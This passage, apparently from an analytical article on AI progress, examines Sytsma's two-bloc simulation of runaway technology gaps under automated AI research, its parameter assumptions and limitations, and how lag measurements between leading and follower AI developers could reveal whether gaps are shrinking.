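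These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend heavily on the range of values Sytsma chose for *a*. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive *a*, meaning that a technology gap tended to widen by itself. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*. The gap therefore reached 100-fold in roughly 78% of the runs in which it tended to widen, but in only 5% of those in which it tended to close.

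The top of that range, 0.50, is partly a guess about leaks. Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's gain from automated AI research would remain as a lasting gap after the follower had imitated what it could. Assuming a twentieth instead would have put the top at about 0.1. The bottom of the range may also be too high, because at −0.30 a technology gap takes more than two years to halve, while rivals now match individual AI models within months. The two aren't quite comparable, though, because the gap in Sytsma's model covers a whole economy.

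The model has only two blocs, so nobody can form an alliance against the leader or sell technology to both sides. It assumes that AI can do all human work and stays under control, and that knowledge spreads at the same rate however large the gap is. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster as they fell further behind, some of the runaway leads would eventually stop growing, though the gap would be very large. The model measures income, not military power. It is more useful for showing what a lasting lead requires than for estimating how likely one is.

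### What would show whether lags are shrinking

Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's progress doubles in speed. The lag that researchers would measure, looking back to when the leader had the follower's present ability, depends on when the follower speeds up:

| When the follower speeds up | Lag after 3 months | Lag after 6 months | Lag after 12 months | Gap in ability after 12 months, in months of old progress |
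|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 6 |
| When it reaches the ability at which the leader sped up | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 12 |
| Never | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 18 |

A shrinking lag would show up within three months. A steady lag is harder to interpret, because for the first six months it looks the same whether the follower will later speed up or keep falling further behind.

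METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, so if the lag had halved, the change should be visible by now. Estimates of the general gap between closed and open-weight models were three or four months both before and after that date, which fits a fixed lag better than a shrinking one. But this is weak evidence, because the estimates come from different methods. If progress across all developers became only 1.4 times as fast, a four-month lag would have fallen to just under three months, a change that current measurements could easily miss.

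Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when its internal models are included. A proper test would therefore compare when the leader and its rivals first had each ability working internally. It would also record whether each new technique was public, since a lag that shrinks because of published research is little evidence of how well anyone keeps secrets.
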